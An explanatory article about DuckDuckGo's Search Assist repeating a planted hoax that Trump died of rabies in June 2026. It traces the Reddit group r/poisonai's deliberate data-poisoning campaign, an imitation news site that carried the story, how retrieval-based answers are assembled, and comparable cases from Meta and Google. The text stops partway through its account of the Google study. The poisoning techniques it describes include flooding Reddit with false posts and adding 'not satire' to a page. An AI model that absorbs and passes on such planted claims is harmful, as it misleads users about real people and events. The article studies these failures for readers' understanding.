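# DuckDuckGo's AI and the False Report That Donald Trump Died of Rabies

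## What DuckDuckGo's AI said and how such answers are made

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed an AI-written answer containing false claims that US President Donald Trump had died of rabies and that Vice President JD Vance was also dead. The answer came from Search Assist, a DuckDuckGo feature that adds a short answer written by a language model to the search results. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text. It writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

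DuckDuckGo is a Pennsylvania company whose search engine competes with Google mainly on privacy. The company estimated that it had 80 million users in November 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *DuckDuckGo launches generative AI search assistant* (2023).

The rabies story began as a joke on Reddit, a site made up of discussion groups. Members of one group, r/poisonai, post absurd falsehoods for AI systems to pick up, and the claim that Vance had died of rabies was a favourite. A website styled as a West Virginia news station, WKNA49, ran an article in which Trump died as well, and Search Assist cited that article.

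### The text of the answer

The fullest record of the answer is a screenshot that the technology news site Futurism published with its report, the first on the subject. It shows the DuckDuckGo results for the search "when did trump die of rabies". The answer at the top gave June 7, 2026, as the date of Trump's death and included a small portrait of him. A section headed "Date of Death" repeated the date. Another, headed "Circumstances Surrounding His Death", described a sequence of events involving Vance, unconventional treatments recommended by Health and Human Services Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and a confirmation that rabies was the cause. Links to two sites, wkna49.com and abcnews.com, appeared below, though the ABC News article had nothing to do with Trump.

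The WKNA49 article gave a fuller story, in which Vance bit Trump on purpose, on Kennedy's recommendation. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* reproduces a passage in which unnamed sources credit Kennedy with the idea, supposedly taken from writings of his youth, that a bite from Vance would bring benefits like "superpowers". Kennedy never recommended rabies, though he has made many doubtful claims about health. Other outlets changed the plot slightly when they retold it. In Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026), for instance, Trump insists on the bite.

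The query in the screenshot presupposes that Trump is dead and asks only for the date. The screenshot proves that Search Assist gave a false answer to someone who asked this way. It doesn't show what a user would have seen after typing "trump news" or "is trump alive", or how many people saw the false answer. Futurism wrote in its headline that the AI feature was "telling users" that Trump was dead, which is accurate but suggests that the answer reached more people than one search can establish.

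### From the planted story to the correction

The Reddit group dates from January 2026 and had about 45,000 members by late June. Tom's Guide dates WKNA49's article to June 7, the date of death that Search Assist gave. It is unclear when the false answer first appeared. If Tom's Guide's date is right, it appeared no earlier than June 7. Futurism had a screenshot by June 25, so the answer could have been visible for a few hours to eighteen days by then.

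Other outlets soon followed Futurism. Dellinger's *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (2026) appeared on the technology site Gizmodo at 4:25 pm Eastern time on June 25, and Jezebel's piece came out at 8:09 that evening; both credit Futurism. IBTimes UK's *DuckDuckGo AI Falsely Claimed Trump Died After Internet Hoax* (2026) went up the next morning, British time, and described the search tool as "briefly" fooled by the hoax. "Briefly" is a guess unless someone knows when the answer first appeared.

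Two public registers of AI failures also list the case. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), dated June 25, names Search Assist, lists both cited sites and links to reports by Futurism, Tom's Guide and the fact-checking site Mimikama. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) has the same date and appears in a similar monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which labels the entry's text as AI-generated. Most of this coverage goes back to a single report, so the number of articles adds little to the evidence. DuckDuckGo's own response is better confirmation. According to the AI Incident Database, the company said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", fixed the result and planned updates.

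Elton Jones wrote his undated Tom's Guide article after Futurism's report and after the correction, since he notes that the tool had stopped presenting the story as fact. The exact time of the fix is unknown.

### What Tom's Guide blamed

Jones went further than the other writers in looking for a cause. His headline calls the error a sign of "a bigger AI problem", which he breaks down into hallucination, weak source verification and data poisoning.

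People who work on language models use "hallucination" to mean a statement by a model that neither its sources nor the facts support. Jones calls the whole event a striking example of hallucination. He also writes that the mistake was not entirely the chatbot's fault, because the falsehood was already on the web when the chatbot searched.

Jones says AI systems habitually repeat what they find without establishing whether the publisher is reliable. He adds that DuckDuckGo's tool took its information from Reddit. The screenshot does not directly support this, since neither of its two links leads to Reddit. The Reddit joke may have reached the answer only through WKNA49, which Jones himself mistook for "an official news channel".

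Data poisoning means planting false or harmful text where an AI system will take it in. Jones applies the term to the members of r/poisonai, who flood their own page with invented headlines, such as one about vanilla soy lattes being legally reclassified as three bean soup, so that AI companies' systems will absorb them. The term covers both text that enters a model during training and text that enters an answer because a search has just fetched it, but Jones does not distinguish between them.

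Other writers gave similarly mixed explanations. Dellinger divides the blame between an AI that aggregated its sources badly, "hallucinating connections" among them, and a coordinated attack by activists. The OECD's entry describes a hallucination "influenced by poisoned training or input data", which covers nearly every possibility. These explanations conflict, however. If Search Assist accurately repeated a false article, the error came from the article and the model invented little, whereas if the model invented the story, the planted article hardly matters. Deciding between them requires knowing what happens between a user's question and the answer.

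### How an AI search answer is made

An ordinary search engine returns a list of links and leaves the reading to the user. In an AI search, a language model also processes some of the pages and writes a summary. This method is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, where retrieval means fetching web pages and passing them to the model. Dark Visitors' *DuckAssistBot*, an entry in a directory of web-crawling programs, explains that fetching pages lets a model use up-to-date information from outside its training data. Without retrieval, a model has no information published after its training ended, so it could only guess at the answer to a question about last week.

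DuckDuckGo's help pages explain in general terms how Search Assist works. They don't record individual searches, so applying them to the rabies query takes some inference.

Whether DuckDuckGo shows an AI answer depends partly on the user's settings. Users can set Search Assist to appear often, sometimes, on-demand or never. The default is "sometimes", so a person who has never opened the settings will get AI answers to some searches without having asked for them. The rest of the decision is automatic. In 2023 DuckDuckGo advised that phrasing a search as a question made an AI answer more likely. If that was still true in 2026, the wording of "when did trump die of rabies" made an AI answer more likely.

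**The search.** Programs called crawlers visit web pages in advance and copy their text into an index, a database that search engines use to find which pages contain which words. DuckDuckGo runs its own crawler, DuckDuckBot, and keeps many indexes, but it takes most of its ordinary links from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. It uses an additional crawler for AI answers. According to Promptwatch's *DuckAssistBot*, another directory entry, this crawler fetches pages in real time, and DuckDuckGo does not use what it collects to train models. An article can therefore appear in an answer soon after it is published. It is not publicly known whether WKNA49's page reached Search Assist through Bing, DuckDuckGo's own index or a fresh visit by the crawler.

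A search usually finds far more pages than a model can use, and software ranks them by how well they fit the query. DuckDuckGo writes that Search Assist scans the web for "relevant content". An article about Trump's death from rabies is very relevant to the question of when he died of rabies, even if every word of it is false. Search engines also use other signals, such as how many established sites link to a page, but DuckDuckGo does not specify which of them Search Assist uses.

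The model seldom receives whole pages. DuckDuckGo explained that the first version of the feature could summarise only a limited amount of text, so the software picked out the sentences that seemed most relevant and sent only those. Selecting sentences by their relevance to the query can leave out a lot, including a satirical site's disclaimer, which may appear at the foot of the page or in a separate "about" section.

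The system then gives the model a text containing the user's question, the chosen passages and some instructions, and the model continues that text with an answer. In 2023 the main instruction was to summarise only the supplied material. DuckDuckGo explained that such models will produce text in response to any prompt, whether or not they "know" the answer, and that restricting them to a source makes invention much less likely. An answer that follows this instruction can still be false if the passages are false.

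Search Assist puts one or two sources under each answer. A "More" button expands the answer into a longer version, which is probably why the rabies answer had headed parts, although the screenshot alone is not enough to confirm this. DuckDuckGo tells users that the responses are auto-generated from the cited sources and that they can follow the links for detail. A user who followed the links in the rabies answer would have found one article with no connection to Trump and another that was the hoax itself. The answer therefore rested on a single page, even though it cited the maximum of two sources.

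DuckDuckGo's 2023 launch post warned that the feature might miss something essential when selecting sentences, that a question might be too complicated to summarize, or that there might be "an underlying error in the source material given". The last of these describes the rabies answer well, though the error differed in scale and intent from the encyclopedia slips DuckDuckGo had in mind.

In 2023, if the feature had already answered a question on a topic, it automatically showed the stored answer to the next person who asked. Otherwise, users had to press a button to have an answer written. Reusing answers saves money and time, but it also means that one bad summary can reach many people. It is not clear whether Search Assist still worked this way in June 2026.

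### From Wikipedia to the open web

The feature that cited WKNA49 originally used a much narrower range of sources. DuckDuckGo launched it as DuckAssist on March 8, 2023, a few months after ChatGPT set off a rush among search companies to add generative AI. DuckAssist answered questions from Wikipedia and occasionally from related works such as Britannica, using models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write the summaries. The company's founder, Gabriel Weinberg, told TechCrunch that the sources were "99%+ Wikipedia".

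DuckDuckGo chose Wikipedia partly because its editorial process is public and its articles cite sources, so readers can trace where a statement came from. The company also reasoned that a model is less likely to hallucinate, or make things up, when it has a decent encyclopedia article to work from. DuckDuckGo still warned that it fully expected mistakes.

DuckAssist worked from a downloaded copy of Wikipedia that was at most a few weeks old. DuckDuckGo said DuckAssist would not appear for questions about anything more recent, which the company thought the ordinary list of results handled better.

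Under the older design, a question asked in late June about a death on June 7 might well have concerned events after the last Wikipedia download, in which case the user would have seen links and no AI answer. If the copy had been recent enough, the system would have searched Wikipedia, which did not contain WKNA49's article. To plant the story, a hoaxer would have had to insert it into a Wikipedia article on Trump or a related subject and keep it there until DuckDuckGo took its next copy. Volunteers closely watch the article on a sitting president, so this would have been hard, though not impossible, and much harder than posting the story on the hoaxer's own website.

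The narrow design had an obvious cost, which was that it left most questions unanswered. DuckDuckGo told users in 2023 not to expect DuckAssist on many of their searches, and said from the start that it planned to add sources. TechCrunch's reporter speculated that a query about current news might one day draw on trusted news media. The widening came in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | DuckAssist launches as a test version, with answers almost entirely from Wikipedia |
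| July 2024 | DuckDuckGo begins to draw answers from sources beyond Wikipedia |
| March 2025 | The feature leaves its test phase, with more answers from web sources |
| January 2026 | DuckDuckGo discusses the feature publicly under the name Search Assist |
| June 2026 | Search Assist cites WKNA49 for Trump's death |

DuckDuckGo's March 2025 announcement, *Private, Useful, and Optional AI*, put the volume at millions of AI-assisted answers a day. TestingCatalog's *DuckDuckGo expands AI search as Duck.ai moves out of beta* reproduces the company's March 6 post and adds that the answers were available worldwide for English-language queries. heise online's *Duck.ai and Assist* reported that users who chose "often" would see them on about 20 percent of searches. It described the answers' sources as expanding from Wikipedia to the entire web in a single step, whereas DuckDuckGo's own note dates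 the first step to July 2024. By either account, the company had stopped limiting the answers to an encyclopedia well before r/poisonai existed.

DuckDuckGo's 2025 announcement called the feature "AI-assisted answers" and said it was previously called DuckAssist. It was called Search Assist by January 7, 2026, when Weinberg and a colleague from the product team devoted an episode of DuckDuckGo's podcast, *Duck Tales* (2026), to it. The crawler's name still includes "DuckAssist".

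DuckDuckGo was expanding its AI answers while also attracting users who didn't want them. Dellinger notes that the company had reported a 30 percent rise in app installations as people left an increasingly AI-heavy Google, and that it had released a browser extension for its "No AI" search at the start of June. That version of the search page removes AI answers, AI-generated images and the company's chatbot, according to eWeek's *Google AI Recommends DuckDuckGo to Users Avoiding AI Search* (2026). The eWeek article, about Google's own AI recommending DuckDuckGo to people who wanted to avoid AI, came out on June 22, three days before Futurism's report. The timing explains some of the glee in the coverage. Dellinger complained that the company had no need to risk its reputation this way.

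DuckDuckGo has always replied to such complaints that its AI is optional, and anyone can turn it off. But the AI is on by default, so a user of the standard search page in June 2026 could see the rabies answer without changing any settings.

### Search Assist and Duck.ai

Several reports confused two products that DuckDuckGo keeps separate. DuckDuckGo writes on one of its help pages, "We currently have two AI features". Duck.ai is a chatbot service where users pick a model from a menu that includes several companies' products. DuckDuckGo passes on their messages without identifying the sender. Search Assist shows its answers among search results, with no model menu and no need for a conversation. Users can turn each feature off separately.

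Users can ask follow-up questions about a Search Assist answer, and those questions go to Duck.ai, which may be why the two products are easy to confuse. Tom's Guide calls the source of the rabies answer a chatbot throughout, and the OECD's entry calls it an "AI search feature" in its summary and a "chatbot" in its explanation. The AI Incident Database correctly names Search Assist. The published screenshot shows an answer at the top of a page of search results, and nothing in it suggests a conversation in Duck.ai.

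Because of the mix-up, Dellinger's list of models may not identify the one behind the answer. He names five: three from OpenAI (gpt-oss-120b and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4), Claude 4.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and Mistral Small 3 24B from the French company Mistral AI. But he attributes them to the "AI search tool and chatbot, Duck.ai" together, without saying which models belong to which. DuckDuckGo publishes such a list only for Duck.ai. That list, on the help page *What AI chat models are available?*, has changed since Gizmodo's article, and the free models now include Claude Haiku 5.5, Mistral Small 4 and GPT-6 Luna. The help page for Search Assist mentions "AI-powered natural language technology" but names no model. DuckDuckGo identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the suppliers when the feature was new, but that was three years earlier, and many models have come out since.

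It is not publicly known which model wrote that Trump had died of rabies. It may have been one of Dellinger's five or another model, so there is no basis for attributing the answer to Anthropic, Mistral or OpenAI in particular. Dellinger argues that the error was not entirely DuckDuckGo's fault, since the company relies on other firms' models and its answers will be wrong whenever those models treat false information as true. DuckDuckGo's 2023 launch post complicates this argument because it describes the suppliers as summarising the sentences "we identify", which means that the model received only text that DuckDuckGo's own software had selected. If the process was still the same in 2026, DuckDuckGo's software had selected the hoax before any outside model summarised it.

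## The Reddit joke and the website that looked like a news station

Reporters have called the rabies story a joke, a hoax, fake news and sabotage. Each word implies something different about the people who wrote it, including whether they wanted anyone to believe the story and, if so, whom.

Satirists write falsehoods that readers are supposed to recognise, whereas hoaxers want someone to believe theirs, at least for a while. Tom's Guide mentions a satirical piece from The Onion, an American parody newspaper, about mosquitoes preferring people who bear the "Mosquito God's Rune Of Punishment".

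Imitation news copies the name, layout or style of a news organisation. It can be satire, as in The Onion, or a hoax, as on HoustonPost.org and FlagStaffPost.com, two sites in a Russian disinformation network. The two sites carried a story claiming that a Secret Service agent named Greg Robertson had found a wiretap at Trump's Mar-a-Lago residence. The Secret Service had no record of an employee by that name. When NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots about Robertson in 2024, several repeated the story as fact and cited the two sites.

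### r/poisonai

The Reddit group r/poisonai describes itself as "the world's #1 source for Accurate, Verified and Trusted Information!" Its members have posted instructions for watering a brick until it grows into a house, and have claimed that blue whales are orange and that the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI* was sold out until a second release in 2030.

In the replies, members pretend the post is true. Some complain that the public has dismissed Vance's death "as a meme". Others scold AI models for answering that he is alive and that the story of his death is "satirical misinformation". If those complaints describe real conversations, some models had already identified the story as a joke.

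*Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (Gray, 2026), an article for the Australian advertising trade site AdNews, put the group's membership at 46,000 in August. That was about 1,000 more than in late June, so the press coverage doesn't seem to have brought in many new members. Gray calls the group "r/poison", but she almost certainly means the same one, because the starting month, the size and the rabies story all match.

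The members chose Reddit because AI systems draw on it heavily. Dellinger cites a report by the trade publication Search Engine Land that found Reddit among the sources mainstream AI models cite most often. Karin Du Chenne of the market research company Kantar told Gray that people on Reddit "speak in normal human language, and that's what the machines love".

The members of r/poisonai clearly want to deceive AI systems. People who visit the group get plenty of warning, starting with its name, so for them it is satire, while for AI systems it is a hoax. But AI systems pass on what they take in, so someone who asks a search engine about Trump and reads that he is dead has been fooled by the group's joke without ever seeing the group.

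It is harder to say whether the members want to fool such people. Schurter (2026), in *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben*, an article for the Swiss news site Watson, calls the campaign targeted sabotage meant to draw attention to problems with AI. Antipov (2026), in *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, describes it as an experiment. Dellinger writes of anti-AI activists and Gray of guerrilla warfare. A group of 45,000 people could include members with each of these motives, and others who just find the posts funny. Antipov, Dellinger and Gray quote no members, so they are inferring the motive from what the group posts.

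The openness of r/poisonai sets it apart from other attempts to influence AI systems through Reddit. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators of a group about biohacking say that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments have been secretly flooding it with posts for chatbots to pick up. The sellers have to make these posts look like ordinary conversation, or the moderators will delete them. Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that poisoning and this kind of marketing work in much the same way, and that which name people use depends on their perspective. He is right about the technique, but the sellers are also deceiving the other members of their forum, which the members of r/poisonai are not doing.

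### How the joke came to include Trump

In the group's favourite story, Vance died of rabies. Tom's Guide mentions a version in which he caught it from a bite to the urethra. Dozens of posts mourned him, and one member shared a fake message from Trump's account on his social network, Truth Social, paying tribute to his vice president.

In that version Trump was alive to write the tribute, so the story of his own death was probably added later, though none of the coverage dates the individual posts. Antipov reports that Brave, another search engine with an AI feature, also repeated the story of Vance's death, but mentions no Brave answer about Trump. This is consistent with the Vance story having circulated separately, but a single answer could easily have left out the part about Trump.

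Gray reproduces one of the posts that extended the joke. It says that Trump died of rabies on Sunday, June 7, 2026, after a bite from "the now-deceased" Vance. It gives Vance's dates as September 11, 2001, to June 5, 2026, which would make him 24, but lists his age as 205. According to the post, Kennedy had told Trump that the bite was perfectly safe and would make him immortal, with "superpowers like spider-man". As evidence, Kennedy cited an article he had written at 14, in red crayon, on a colouring sheet from the restaurant chain Waffle House.

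Nobody who reads the whole post could take it for news. But its opening sentence gives a full name, a cause of death and an exact date with the correct day of the week. Anyone who copied only that sentence would have a plain announcement of the president's death.

### WKNA49

The article that Search Assist cited told the same story in the style of a local news report. Its website's name recalls that of a real television station, WKNA-TV, which began broadcasting on channel 49 in Charleston, West Virginia, in the autumn of 1953. The station belonged to a local businessman, Joseph L. Smith Jr., and showed ABC programmes alongside its own, including a cooking show and a children's programme called *The 49ers Club*.

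Most television sets of the time could not receive channel 49 without an expensive converter, and the rugged terrain around Charleston weakened the signal. WKNA-TV was losing about $16,000 a month by early 1955 and went off the air that February. Smith tried and failed to revive it, and it lost its licence in 1965.

The website calls itself WKNA49 and presents itself as a West Virginia news station. It shares its letters, number and state with the old station. Coincidence is unlikely, though there is no evidence of a connection beyond the name. An old name can make a new site look credible, because anyone who looks it up will find a real broadcaster. Chatbots have confused similar names before. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a NewsGuard audit in 2025 in which chatbots with web search confused century-old news publications with Russian propaganda sites that used lookalike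 names.

Tom's Guide made a similar mistake when it called WKNA49 "an official news channel" and found it especially worrying that such a channel had reported Trump's death. Jezebel calls it a fake news site that "appears to largely run off of AI", and Antipov describes it as a site disguised as a local news outlet. Those two descriptions are much more plausible, since the real channel 49 had been off the air for 71 years.

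It is unclear who runs the site, as Jezebel, Tom's Guide and Antipov name no owner or editor. Jezebel has the impression that AI writes much of the content but gives no evidence for this. None of the three articles mentions whether the site labels itself as satire, which would mean that the operator, at least, had not tried to deceive human readers.

Even if Tom's Guide is right that the WKNA49 article dates from June 7, it is also uncertain whether the article or the Reddit posts came first. The published accounts generally place the Reddit posts first. Jezebel writes that the site drew its story from r/poisonai, Antipov writes that the site's version surfaced later, and an AI Incident Database summary of a Mimikama article says that WKNA 49 "picked up this narrative". But none of them gives a date for a Reddit post about Trump's death. The post that Gray reproduces describes June 7 in the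 past tense, so it may date from that day or any time afterwards.

Comparing this post with the passage from WKNA49 that Tom's Guide reproduces gives better evidence:

| Detail | Reddit post | WKNA49 article |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the claim about Kennedy | None, only the word "reportedly" | "Sources familiar with the situation" |
| Effect of the bite | Immortality and powers like Spider-Man's | "Biological benefits" similar to superpowers |
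| Kennedy's evidence | His own article, in red crayon on a Waffle House colouring sheet | "Literature" from his youth, about infections and immortality |

The two texts are too similar to be independent. "Literature Kennedy produced during his youth" would be a strange thing to invent from nothing, but it makes sense as a sober rewording of the crayon article. This suggests that the joke came first and that a person or program tidied it up. However, a Reddit user could have turned the vague "literature" into a colouring sheet, or the same person could have written both texts.

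The article also calls Trump "the former president", although he was in office in June 2026. A language model whose training data ended before he returned to office in January 2025 might make that mistake, but so might a human writer who thought "former" was the right word for a president who had died.

If Jezebel is right that the site runs largely on AI, there are at least three possible explanations for the article. A satirist may have used a language model to write a joke. A supporter of r/poisonai may have built a convincing page to deceive search engines. Or the site may automatically rewrite whatever is popular on Reddit to attract visitors. In that case, nobody may have intended to say anything about Trump, and WKNA49's own software was the first to repeat the joke as fact. WKNA49 is certainly imitation news, but the evidence doesn't show which explanation is correct, so it may or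 may not be a hoax. Search Assist's answer was neither satire nor a hoax, since nobody at DuckDuckGo wanted users to believe that Trump was dead.

### Mistakes about where the story came from

Several accounts get the path from Reddit to DuckDuckGo wrong. Gray leaves out WKNA49 and writes that DuckDuckGo's language model absorbed and repeated the Reddit post. She also reports that the false answer appeared when users asked whether the president was dead, a less leading question than the one in the published screenshot, but she gives no record of such a search. Tom's Guide discusses WKNA49 but treats it as a second victim of the joke rather than the page the AI drew on.

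The OECD's entry is more confusing about the order of events. The article came first, and DuckDuckGo's Search Assist cited it as a source. The entry's summary gets this right, describing the AI as "citing fabricated news". But the entry also describes the chatbot's false output and then continues, "This false information was disseminated, including by a news channel". A reader could easily conclude that the AI made the mistake and a broadcaster then repeated it.

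The entry is machine-written, and its term "news channel" may come from the phrase in Tom's Guide. If so, a journalist mistook an imitation for a real station, and an AI system then repeated the mistake in a public register of AI errors. The difference matters to anyone who uses the register to study such cases, because more careful journalists can keep newsrooms from repeating AI errors, but keeping AI systems from repeating false articles requires a better choice of sources.

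### How the joke stopped looking like a joke

A visitor to r/poisonai can tell that the rabies story is false without knowing anything about Trump's health. The group is named for its purpose, the neighbouring posts are about orange whales, the replies are too unanimous, and Vance's age is given as 205. Antipov points out that a person who sees dozens of matching comments in a strange Reddit group recognises a coordinated prank, but an algorithm may count them as agreement.

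Most of these clues are outside the story itself, so they disappear when someone retells it elsewhere. WKNA49's page shows a station's name instead of "poisonai" and leaves out the group's replies. Clues inside the text are more likely to survive a retelling, but the rewrite weakened those too. It replaced the crayon and the colouring sheet with "literature" and left out Spider-Man. Search Assist then shortened the story again, reducing Kennedy's advice about superpowers to a mention of unconventional treatments. Given Kennedy's record of doubtful health claims, that detail sounded almost believable.

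People can miss the joke at that point as well. The writer at Tom's Guide knew the story was false and still took the site for a real news channel. The blog post *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial* describes an AI-generated newsroom that fooled several readers, including the blogger. They believed a well-written and apparently well-cited story about a company that bought struggling newspapers and replaced their staff with AI. The blogger suspects the site exists to plant propaganda in language models.

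A person who doubts a page can look around the site or search for the same news elsewhere. A language model that is given only a few selected sentences may have no other evidence to use. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a journalist who got ChatGPT and Google's AI tools to tell users that he was exceptionally good at eating hot dogs. The chatbots sometimes flagged the claim as a possible joke, until he added to his page that it was not satire. A satire label on WKNA49 might therefore have helped, if it was among the sentences the model received. But the hot dog test also shows how easily an author can make a false claim more convincing to a model by denying that it is a joke.

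### Reddit's rules and the satire defence

Reddit had not closed the group when Gray's article appeared in August. A spokesperson told her that the company bans accounts, relies on moderators and uses language models to detect coordinated fake behaviour. The spokesperson said recent improvements were blocking 23 million views of spam a day and had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments. The remarks Gray quotes are about spam and manipulation in general, and do not explain why Reddit allows r/poisonai to continue.

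The spokesperson also described a rule that could apply to it. Reddit prohibits AI-generated content that "deliberately misleads people" about real events or the actions of real individuals, or that presents itself as human-made. The rabies posts make false claims about real individuals, but the rule, as described, covers only AI-generated content, so a member who types out a joke by hand has not broken it. A member who used AI to make a post could still argue that it misleads machines rather than people.

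That reply amounts to saying that the group is clearly satire, which is true on the group's own page but much less convincing for a copy. Readers of WKNA49's article or Search Assist's answer had no way of knowing that the claim came from a joke, even though 45,000 people elsewhere were laughing at it.

Any satirist's work can be copied, and The Onion is not to blame if a careless reader believes in the rune. The members of r/poisonai have a weaker defence because they want AI systems to repeat their posts as fact outside the group. The satire defence covers what visitors see on Reddit, but a post that an AI system repeats also reaches people who won't see the rest of the page.

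## Whether the answer was a hallucination

Tom's Guide and Dellinger both blamed the rabies answer at least partly on hallucination. In everyday use, the word covers almost any false output. Engadget's *Meta explains why its AI claimed Trump's assassination attempt didn't happen* defines it as giving false or misleading responses to factual questions, whether the cause is inaccurate training data or a model's difficulty with several sources at once. The rabies answer was a hallucination by that definition. Researchers who test AI search answers often ask more narrowly whether the model kept to the pages it received.

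### Faithfulness and truth

A statement in an AI search answer is faithful, or "grounded", if the cited pages support it, and true if it agrees with the facts. Readers can check faithfulness from the cited pages alone, but they need other evidence to check truth.

A statement can have either property without the other. Search Assist cited two pages for the rabies answer: WKNA49's false article and an ABC News story about an Ohio man who died of rabies. Imaginary answers built on those two pages illustrate all four combinations:

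| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | An answer cites ABC News for an Ohio man's death from rabies | An answer cites WKNA49 for Trump's death from rabies |
| Unsupported | An answer cites WKNA49 for the statement that Trump is alive | An answer cites ABC News for Trump's death from rabies |

Of these four, only the answer that cites ABC News for Trump's death is a hallucination in the strict sense, because neither its source nor the facts support it. Some researchers also count true statements that the source doesn't support, because a model that departs from its sources is unreliable even when it happens to be right.

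Strictly speaking, a model's sources are the text it received with the question. Outsiders can't see that text, so they use the cited pages instead. This is a reasonable substitute for Search Assist, since DuckDuckGo tells users that it generates the answers from the sources it cites. But if the software also gave the model a Reddit post without linking to it, as Tom's Guide's account would require, the model could have faithfully copied a text that readers had no way of finding.

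Neither test detects what an answer leaves out. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI answers to medical questions, mentions an audit in which the vast majority of answers about baby care and pregnancy omitted basic medical safeguards. Such an answer could harm someone even if every sentence in it were faithful and true.

### The rabies answer, claim by claim

The table below applies both tests to the main parts of the answer. The answer only implied the claim in the last row, since a link under an answer presents the linked page as evidence.

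| Claim | Does a cited page support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump died of rabies | Yes, WKNA49 | No |
| He died on June 7, 2026 | Probably, WKNA49 | No |
| Vance played a part in his death | Yes, WKNA49, in which Vance bit him | No |
| Kennedy recommended unconventional treatments | Loosely, WKNA49, in which he recommended the bite | No |
| ABC News backs up the story | No, its article did not mention Trump | No |

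The model's claims about Trump's supposed death and Vance's role appear to be faithful summaries of a false page, so they aren't hallucinations in the strict sense.

The source of the date is less certain. Tom's Guide reports that WKNA49 announced Trump's death on June 7, which may not be the day the article said he died, and the passage it reproduces contains no date. The Reddit post that the article resembles gives June 7 as the day of death, so the article probably did too. But Search Assist may have used the article's date as the date of death. This would be a hallucination in the strict sense, though a small one, and an easy error to make when the user has asked for a date.

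The answer's description of Kennedy's advice matches the source less closely. In WKNA49's version, Kennedy recommended the bite when Trump was not yet ill, whereas "unconventional treatments" sounds more like a remedy for someone who already had rabies. If the answer presented the advice that way, it distorted its source, but the basic idea that Kennedy gave Trump strange medical advice came from WKNA49's page.

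The link to ABC News is a different kind of error. Nothing suggests that the ABC News report was inaccurate, but it was wrongly presented as evidence about Trump. It most likely ranked highly because it was about a man dying of rabies and so shared several words with the user's search. It is unclear whether the language model chose the link or DuckDuckGo's software attached it. If the software attached it, the model did not cause this error.

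This link is also the best evidence, though weak, for Dellinger's remark that the AI was "hallucinating connections" between sources. The phrase would be accurate if the answer had mixed details of the Ohio case into the story of Trump's death, but nothing in the published descriptions of the answer suggests that it did.

Still, the ABC News link may have made the answer more believable than the WKNA49 link did. Few people outside West Virginia would recognise a local station's name, but most Americans know ABC News. A user who saw both addresses and clicked neither could reasonably have concluded that a national broadcaster had confirmed the local report.

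### Meta AI and the shooting of Trump

An earlier false answer about Trump is an example of a hallucination in the strict sense. On July 13, 2024, a gunman wounded him at a campaign rally in Pennsylvania. Over the following days, Meta AI, the assistant in Facebook and Meta's other apps, sometimes denied that the shooting had happened.

DFRLab's *How AI tools fueled online conspiracy theories after Trump assassination attempt* (2024) describes one supposed exchange, which three accounts on X shared in identical screenshots. In it, the chatbot "tried to search for the latest information on Donald Trump" and found nothing about an assassination attempt. One of the accounts attributed this to the "Deep state". If the screenshots are genuine, the chatbot reported finding nothing, which is milder than a denial because it can accurately describe a failed search.

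Meta's vice president for global policy, Kaplan (2024), wrote in *Review of Fact-Checking Label and Meta AI Responses* that the problem was not the result of bias. Futurism quotes him as saying that such responses "are referred to as hallucinations" and affect all generative AI systems. According to The Decoder, Meta also acknowledged that its AI's answers were limited by its training data, so events after training could "create some issues".

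For a time Meta had also stopped the assistant from answering any questions about the shooting. Futurism presents this as a reaction to criticism of the false answers. SiliconANGLE's *Meta faces AI accuracy issues as tech industry tackles hallucinations, deepfakes* reports the opposite order, in which the assistant at first declined to answer, users complained, and Meta changed it, after which it sometimes gave false answers. Kaplan's wording fits SiliconANGLE's version better, since he wrote that Meta had blocked the answers "rather than have Meta AI give incorrect information".

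Meta's account suggests that the model answered falsely because its training ended before July 13. It had processed a great deal of text about Trump, but none that mentioned this shooting. When asked whether someone had shot him, it produced the continuation that best fitted that text, which was that nobody had. The answer was definite even though the model had no information either way, and no page supported it.

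Search Assist's rabies answer repeated what its source contained, so if DuckDuckGo's software had selected an accurate page about Trump instead of WKNA49's, the same model with the same instructions would probably have given an accurate answer. Better sources alone would not have helped Meta AI, because every major news organisation was already reporting the shooting in July 2024 and the model was answering from its training. Meta first had to get current reports to the model and make sure that the model used them.

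Search Assist already had that remedy, retrieval, and the hoax got in through it. A model trained before June 2026 with no web access would have had no record of Trump's death and would probably have denied it. That denial would have been correct, although the same behaviour embarrassed Meta in 2024.

Kaplan's post also described an error that he didn't call a hallucination. Someone had doctored a photograph of Trump with his fist raised after the shooting to make the Secret Service agents around him appear to be smiling. Meta's systems correctly put a fact-check label on the fake, then put the same label on the genuine photograph. Kaplan blamed the close similarity between the two images. The ABC News link looks like the same kind of mistake, in which software matched two things because they resembled each other.

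### Google's AI Overviews and the one claim in nine

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a study conducted at Washington University in St. Louis, is the most detailed measurement of how often AI search answers depart from their sources. It examined AI Overviews, the answers that Google shows above its search results. Google has maintained that they generally don't hallucinate in the way other language model products might, because the model works from retrieved pages, and the study tested that claim.

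The researchers collected searches trending in the United States in 19 subject categories, from sports to health, and ran 55,393 of them through Google between March 13 and April 21, 2026. An automated browser typed each one with no stored history, so earlier searches could not affect the results. Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of the searches, or 13.7 percent. Overviews appeared far more often for questions than for other searches, including 72.6 percent of questions beginning with "when."

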